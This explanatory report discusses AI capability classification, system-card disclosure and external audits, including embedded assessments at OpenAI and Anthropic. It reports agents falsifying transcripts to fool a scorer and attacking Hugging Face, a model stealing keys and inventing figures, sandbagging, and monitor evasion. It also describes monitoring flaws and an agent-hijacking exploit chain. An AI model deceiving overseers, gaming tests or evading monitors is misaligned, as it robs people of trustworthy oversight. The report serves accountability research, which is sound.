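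OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies firing them for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but it did not say what the breach was. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

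The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyze the attack. The investigators asked to see the employees' personal phones and found that some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on.

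Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three employees deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says he removed company secrets from a proposal on preserving visible reasoning, and shared it with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes the reason she reports harder to understand.

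None of this settles who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with what Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They also erased a record that might have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI's case. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against quieter employees. OpenAI's refusal to give details protects privacy in an employment dispute, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim its defense depends on.

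The researchers' concern about visible reasoning matters for classification because evaluators rely on that reasoning to catch sandbagging. In its October statement, OpenAI agreed that keeping frontier models monitorable requires commitments from the whole industry, including itself.

The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the real reason for them. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, so remaining staff can't rely on a denial. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organizations. He wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help a company with real secrets to protect, because it could show which rule an employee had broken. An independent review reporting to the board could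 examine the confidential evidence without publishing it.

In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also wanted the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

OpenAI has since agreed to let several outside groups assess its models from inside the company, but the terms limit what employees can reveal this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee who knows that a test was badly run could therefore help by telling Apollo where to find the logs, so that Apollo can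 try to confirm the problem independently.

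## What should developers disclose, and would it reveal a wrong classification?

Most outsiders have no employee to point them to the logs, so they have to rely on the system card. They can use it to catch a false negative only if it has enough detail to retrace the developer's reasoning. If the developer reports only that a model solved 40% of some set of tasks, outsiders can't tell whether that score means the model is dangerous.

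| What the report should state | What an outsider could find with it |
|---|---|
| The threshold, in the wording the developer applied | A rule the developer read too narrowly |
| The result that would have crossed it, fixed before testing | A line that moved after the score came in |
| The elicitation: tools, time, attempts per task, refusal rate | A low score that reflects weak effort |
| The number of independent trials | A clean result too small to exclude the danger |
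| A human baseline | A modest-looking score that matches an expert's |
| Results with and without safeguards | A refusal mistaken for inability, or a capable model behind one thin filter |
| The reasoning from results to classification | A conclusion that the results don't support |

None of this would directly show a capability that the evaluators missed. It would show how much room they left for missing one.

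### What reports left out in 2025

In 2025, developers' disclosures were weakest on the last row. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them at High. It published results from four biology tests of o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test could barely measure further improvement, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results placed o3 below the threshold. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous in biology and published six multiple-choice results with no human comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

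Elicitation was just as hard to judge. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing and 0.51 in earlier testing by METR. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

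The models may all have been correctly cleared. The trouble is that the reports would have looked much the same if they hadn't been.

Disclosure has improved in some areas. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gave warning lines for its biology tests and included results from a helpful-only version. Anthropic's cards still have a gap in the second row. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic asked expert teams to work on hard biology and chemistry problems with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Unless Anthropic specifies one, each new model can be slightly better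 than the last and still be classified below CB-2.

Anthropic gives outsiders some information they can use to check its classification. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model. If a later model overcomes them, Anthropic will have to find another reason for the rating or change it.

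For AI research, the same card makes a numerical claim, that Anthropic's internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Two months later, according to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. thezvi argues that Anthropic could then no longer be confident in its conclusion for Mythos 5.2. METR's estimate was for a more recent internal model, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. But more data could settle this dispute, unlike the one over CB-2.

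### Testing with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model twice. The first test uses a helpful-only version and estimates what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. The second uses the version customers get and checks whether the safeguards hold.

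To show why both matter, they tested four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. Models almost never refuse such mild questions, so the scores could serve as a proxy for ability without safeguards. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
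|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. o1 is about as accurate but could be acceptable as an online service, provided that OpenAI protects the weights and keeps attackers from fine-tuning the refusals away. Readers need both accuracy scores and compliance rates to distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which has similar accuracy, and from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a similar compliance rate.

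If the cut-off moves to 80%, all four models might count as fit for release. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues call their cut-offs arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the study. They also used only 39 requests, so a compliance rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. The study demonstrates the method well, but its results are weak evidence of how dangerous those models were.

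One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that its safeguards are reliable. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates on a harmless model help in planning for the next one. A better reply is that the judgment that a model is harmless may be a false negative, and the safeguard results show everyone how much protection is left if it is.

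When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry in March 2025, OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version without saying how low, and Google reported results only for the version with safeguards. Meta published one sentence on its tests of Llama 3.1 for weapons risks, saying it had found no meaningful uplift. DeepSeek's model card for V3 included no safety evaluation. Outside testers mostly got the version with safeguards. By late 2026 that had changed at OpenAI, at least for SecureBio.

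### A worked example: GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and the lighter Sol, on November 17, 2026. Both models are classified as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and only Astra is classified as High in AI self-improvement, according to the classifications quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Critical is OpenAI's top level, so the cybersecurity rating can't be too low. The ratings to check are those below Critical, mainly biology for both models and self-improvement for Sol.

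**Threshold and crossing result.** OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests it used to assess High from those it used to assess Critical, and lists others as informational. Readers can therefore tell which scores bear on each classification, which was often impossible in 2025. For self-improvement, thezvi describes five tests, such as finding the cause of failed research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. Astra and Sol were close on an overall capability index but differed substantially on several other tests. Whether Sol belongs below High depends on how OpenAI weighs conflicting results, so readers need to know the weighting as well as the scores.

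**Elicitation.** OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on the High biology tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical ones. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognized the tests and held back. The disclosures are consistent with that guess but don't confirm it. thezvi would like to see more curiosity about why some scores fell.

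Developers should disclose how many trials a test used and how well human experts did on it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test that asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If OpenAI marked each prediction right or wrong, a model that got about half of them right would have a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 30% to 70%. Readers would also need to know how well biologists predict the same experiments. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and with 21 results it would be a weak basis for a rating.

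**Before and after safeguards.** SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one version of the model with no biological safeguards, one without the separate filters that surround the model, and others with all safeguards on. The fully protected versions refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening, but an early version without the outer filters rarely refused. The model's own refusals, one of two layers of protection, were mostly missing, and tests of the finished product couldn't have shown this. SecureBio got access on October 26, told OpenAI about its preliminary findings four days later, and then received an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

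Outside testers disagreed about Astra's abilities in biology. Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out alone, found large improvements. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with threats. These tests measure different things, so the results could all be right. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the disagreement. Even so, after reading the card, thezvi doubted that the models had reached Critical in biology but wasn't confident that they hadn't. A practiced reader could see from the card where the rating might be wrong, but didn't have enough evidence to settle the question.

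### Stating the assumptions

A developer could make such disputes easier to resolve by stating its assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require this. For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions behind an evaluation that finds no danger: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, a model that fails the proxy task can't do the real one, and the evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

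The assumption about proxy tasks fails if any route to a weapon avoids the skill that the test measures. Predicting what a model's successors will be able to do requires further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger for somebody to notice them.

Barnett and Thiergart want the developer to justify each assumption, publish the justification where that is safe, and have outside experts review it. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI would have to defend the assumption that Astra was not deliberately underperforming on its biology tests, so critics would know which claim they had to disprove.

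They also want regulators to halt development when the justification is inadequate. That makes the proposal much more demanding, because they think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified. A developer facing a halt would have a strong incentive to word its assumptions so vaguely that nobody could reject them. Regulators could require the disclosure without the halt. A developer could then admit that an assumption was shaky and release the model anyway, but the public would at least know about the weakness.

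Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes fairly close to this. Its chapter on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. The chapter also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. An outsider with evidence of that would know which part of the argument to challenge.

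### Disclosure after release

On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

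Under rules OpenAI published on September 16, any employee can flag a possible case of misalignment, and safety and alignment staff investigate and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines OpenAI aims for: six business days for cases that are ready to publish, 12 for those that need a minor investigation, and no fixed limit for complex ones. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen in the group with no limit. Complex investigations take time, but this leaves the cases most likely to involve outside victims without a deadline.

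OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model that was asked for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still couldn't get them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates another case to October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, nobody noticed the October case for months.

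These reports can help outsiders find a false negative, but only indirectly. A model that steals access keys has shown an ability as well as a bad tendency, so developers should state in each report whether the incident changes any of the model's ratings. Some missed capabilities involve no misbehavior. For example, a model may reveal that it is much better at chemistry than its tests suggested by answering a permitted question well. OpenAI also warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment happens, so readers can infer little from a month with few reported incidents.

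OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, the company decides which cases become public. Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws wouldn't cover the wiki posts and similar events, and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

Outsiders found the wiki posts on a public website, but testing a model directly is riskier for them. A researcher has to ask the model for help with a weapon to find out whether it will give it, and that request looks like misuse. Developers commonly forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, so the researcher could lose their account or face a lawsuit.

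Many software companies publish an address for reporting security flaws and promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, report privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. An AI developer could promise the same if the researcher doesn't act on dangerous output or pass it on. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it wouldn't protect a researcher from prosecutors or from someone else whose systems the test damaged.

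The channel would also have to accept reports that a classification is wrong, not just reports of a broken safeguard. Like a good system card, a useful report would include the threshold, the elicitation, the number of trials and a human comparison. Someone other than the people who made the classification should decide whether to reopen it. SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 shows how quickly a developer can fix a flaw once an outsider reports it, but OpenAI had given SecureBio special access. Uninvited researchers don't have the helpful-only model or a contact expecting their results.

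### What disclosure can cost

Published test questions can leak into training data, but developers can publish the method and results without the questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 78 model releases. OpenAI used unpublished experiments in Bio-Probe, which is another way to keep answers out of training data. When questions are withheld, readers can't judge their quality, so an outside examiner should see them.

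Disclosure can also help attackers, mainly by revealing the prompts that worked and the exact weaknesses of a safeguard. Most of the list is fairly harmless, because a refusal rate or a number of trials doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Bowen and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive, developers should at least say publicly whether a model crossed each preset line. Under their proposal, developers would send the full methods and results to a government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary for the model card.

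Confidential filing makes sense for the small part of the evidence that is hazardous to publish. For the rest, it would shield developers from criticism without protecting anyone. It also works only if the government body has staff who can spot a badly run biology test and is willing to contradict the developer in public. A developer that withholds something should state in the published version what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

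Longer reports don't necessarily help. Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and found that Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. The model card says that attack testing "satisfied required launch thresholds," which gives a reader nothing to check. By contrast, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and that the best models refuse over 90%, so a reader can see that Sol was behind.

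A developer that suffers for reporting bad results may also test less thoroughly next time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often when describing their work, and that they resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI could have avoided the bad press by not running those tests. A standard list of required results would make it harder to skip tests, because a missing result would be obvious.

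But a developer can fill in every row truthfully after half-hearted testing. If it reported three days of elicitation with basic tools, readers would know that this was too little, but they wouldn't know what a month would have found unless somebody ran the longer test.

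## What can outside auditors find that the developer missed?

An outside auditor could run that longer test. But retesting the model won't show whether the developer misread its own rules or whether its internal monitoring has gaps. How much auditors can find depends mostly on the access the developer gives them.

### Four kinds of outside check

| Check | Access it needs | Errors it can catch | What it tends to miss |
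|---|---|---|---|
| Interface testing: outsiders send the model tasks and attacks over a connection that the developer provides | The customer version and one that rarely refuses, ideally with the model's reasoning visible | Missed capabilities; overstated safeguards on the product | Misread rules; weak protections inside the company |
| Evidence review: outsiders recheck the developer's results and reasoning | Test logs, transcripts, and the argument behind the classification | Misapplied thresholds; missed capabilities that left traces in the records | Anything the developer didn't test or record |
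| Compliance audit: outsiders compare what the company did with what its framework requires | Approval records, internal policies, interviews | Misapplied thresholds; required safeguards that nobody built | A dangerous model that the developer cleared by the rules |
| Embedded assessment: outsiders work inside the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | Potentially all three errors, especially overstated safeguards on internal use | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

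Interface testing is the most familiar of these. OpenAI has supported it on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its key safety claims, so METR could review evidence as well as run tests. The evidence mattered more than the tests, because Sol's cheating spoiled METR's main measurement. But if OpenAI had left out an unfavorable benchmark score, METR might not have known. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published.

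Interface tests are better at exposing weak safeguards on a product. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the center found two security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections stood in the way. The center then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, giving the center control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. Early access to the product helped the center's experts understand how OpenAI had built it.

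A compliance audit could have addressed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before the launch, but it couldn't have determined whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because that requires testing the model. Anthropic's yearly review of its procedures has the same limit.

Some weaknesses are almost impossible to find without access to a developer's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, describes the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitor was much less likely to examine it. METR called the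 flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor sending ordinary prompts through an interface would not have found it, even after ten thousand of them.

### How much an audit leaves to trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit relies on the company's unverified claims.

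| Level | What the auditors do | How much confidence it gives | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Supports conclusions about that system, if the company's information is sound | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Supports conclusions about the company's practices as well as its models | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
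| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Higher again, but short of ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods that hold up even if the company tries to deceive them | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit can catch an honest error, and often a careless one. It is much less likely to catch a developer that shares reassuring results and withholds a worrying one. This is a serious limitation, because misleading statements are what the public most needs an independent party to catch.

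The embedded assessments of 2026 came after this scale and don't fit neatly on it. METR saw far more of Anthropic's monitoring than an ordinary outside tester would, which resembles AAL-2. But it examined only part of one system, and an AAL-2 audit is supposed to cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to want that breadth, because an audit of OpenAI's product filters would have missed the unfiltered agents that attacked Hugging Face.

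They also want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true. An audit of Astra as a chat product, for example, could have expired the day OpenAI put the model into its always-on agents. Customers would then know they were relying on an expired result.

### Designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before an embedded assessment starts.

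| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the access that employees doing similar risk work or senior alignment researchers have; the developer must explain any refusal |
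| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously, with flexible, periodic reviews as a stopgap |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protections | Agree on all of these in advance |
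| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter; the developer can redact sensitive information but not bad news |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; in time, a government body if the problem remains unresolved |

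Developers worry about trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, escorts, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

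The legal worry is harder to address. Evaluators' records could become evidence, as happened when a court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Developers would be most tempted to use such a clause after the evaluators had found a wrongly cleared model, so it would undermine the assessment.

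A bigger gap for catching false negatives is that the recommended minimum, which covers risks from a company's internal use of AI, doesn't include rechecking whether a model is dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. A developer could adopt every recommendation in the table and still release a model whose biology rating was wrong. Embedded assessment is for now mainly a check on safeguards, though Charnock and colleagues want assessments to expand into other areas, and alignment tests may catch a model that hides its abilities.

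### Testing a developer's claims one at a time

Even with good access, an evaluator has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research starts from the developer's safety argument and tests the claims that hold it up. In its work with OpenAI, the worry is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against the people trying to control it. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

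1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo could look for training tasks in which a model scored better by getting around its overseers. For the third, it needs records from real work inside the company. The fourth claim supports the other three, because finding no attempts in the records means much less if a model can hide its reasoning. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra was good at avoiding a monitor when told to.

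Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, where a model conceals what it is trying to do. It wants outsiders to examine the whole later stage of training, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. A finished model that recognizes tests may behave well in all of them, but an earlier version might have shown signs of scheming.

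The method would work just as well for capability ratings. An auditor could work through the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare. If the auditor disproved one, the developer could no longer clear the model with an argument that relied on it, though this wouldn't show that the model was dangerous.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back on August 5 and 6. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI produced a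 fuller set of transcripts for a third visit on August 15 and 16.

The return visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators kept seeing "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and took it for a stage in a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that was organizing much of the others' work. If they had investigated for only two days, they could easily have published the mistake.

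They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, plus about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and thought. The transcripts were extremely long, and each of the three would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them all in the six days. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. Greenblatt later wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand," according to Mother Jones.

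The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but the 7% includes only what they detected. Any auditor who works from logs now has to ask whether the model could have edited them.

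OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes were out of scope. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators set out to explain what the agents did, and did not try to establish why staff let the runs continue after the June alert or whether OpenAI had rated the models correctly. These two questions matter most for accountability.

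OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing this, but any auditor who needs an invitation to come back will feel some of the same pressure.

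### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI named the first four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the program partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

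| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; a second assessment of monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
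| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

None of these descriptions includes rechecking a biology or cybersecurity rating. The work could still uncover a false negative indirectly, for instance if Apollo found that a model had hidden its capabilities. Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

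Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, because readers will see any refusals.

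Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction matters a great deal because one of the attacking models in July was internal-only. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version, and the public will have to trust the directors to act on the findings.

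Apollo has somewhat stronger protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits essential to the arrangement.

Critics quickly pointed out that this fell far short of an employee's access. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could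 read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

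The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR wanted. The lack of industry standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why assessors can't read Slack. Two employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and an assessor with ordinary access to staff and their messages would have had a decent chance of hearing about those warnings.

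Even so, six people for four months is far more than three people for six days, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce was starting in December and Apollo's work would last into 2027, so neither group had results to publish in November, and critics then could judge only the terms.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea, but general support does not give evaluators access.

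### Have outsiders changed a decision before release?

The timing suggests that preliminary findings from SecureBio, an outside evaluator, prompted OpenAI to strengthen GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release, although OpenAI may already have been working on a fix. The episode concerned those refusals, not the model's biology rating.

METR and Redwood also found problems in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Each had one researcher examine it between July 21 and August 11, separately from the investigation of the attack. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and another might have let coding agents escape their restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood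 haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Both examples are about safeguards. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic came closer to changing a classification, but it only cast doubt on the company's rating.

If an auditor persuaded a developer to raise a rating before release, the public might never know, because the system card would show only the higher rating. Developers could fix this by recording a provisional rating before the auditors arrive and publishing it next to the final one. They would also have to let the auditors say publicly what they had recommended. Otherwise, the public couldn't tell whether an auditor had agreed with the final rating or been overruled.

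## Who checks the auditors?

An auditor may have reasons besides the evidence to agree with a developer's rating. The developer usually chooses the auditor, controls what it sees and decides whether to invite it back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR admitted a similar worry when it wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

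An audit is worse than no audit when it catches fewer dangerous models than the checks it replaces. Suppose a developer has wrongly cleared four dangerous models, and wary customers, insurers and regulators would catch two of them by checking for themselves. An auditor then examines all four, catches one and certifies the other three. If everyone else stops checking, three dangerous models are in use instead of two.

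Supporters of certification want others to rely on it. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman suggest that insurers could charge verified developers less and buyers could require verification. Relying on certificates makes sense if they are accurate, which depends heavily on the auditors' incentives.

### The Gujarat trial

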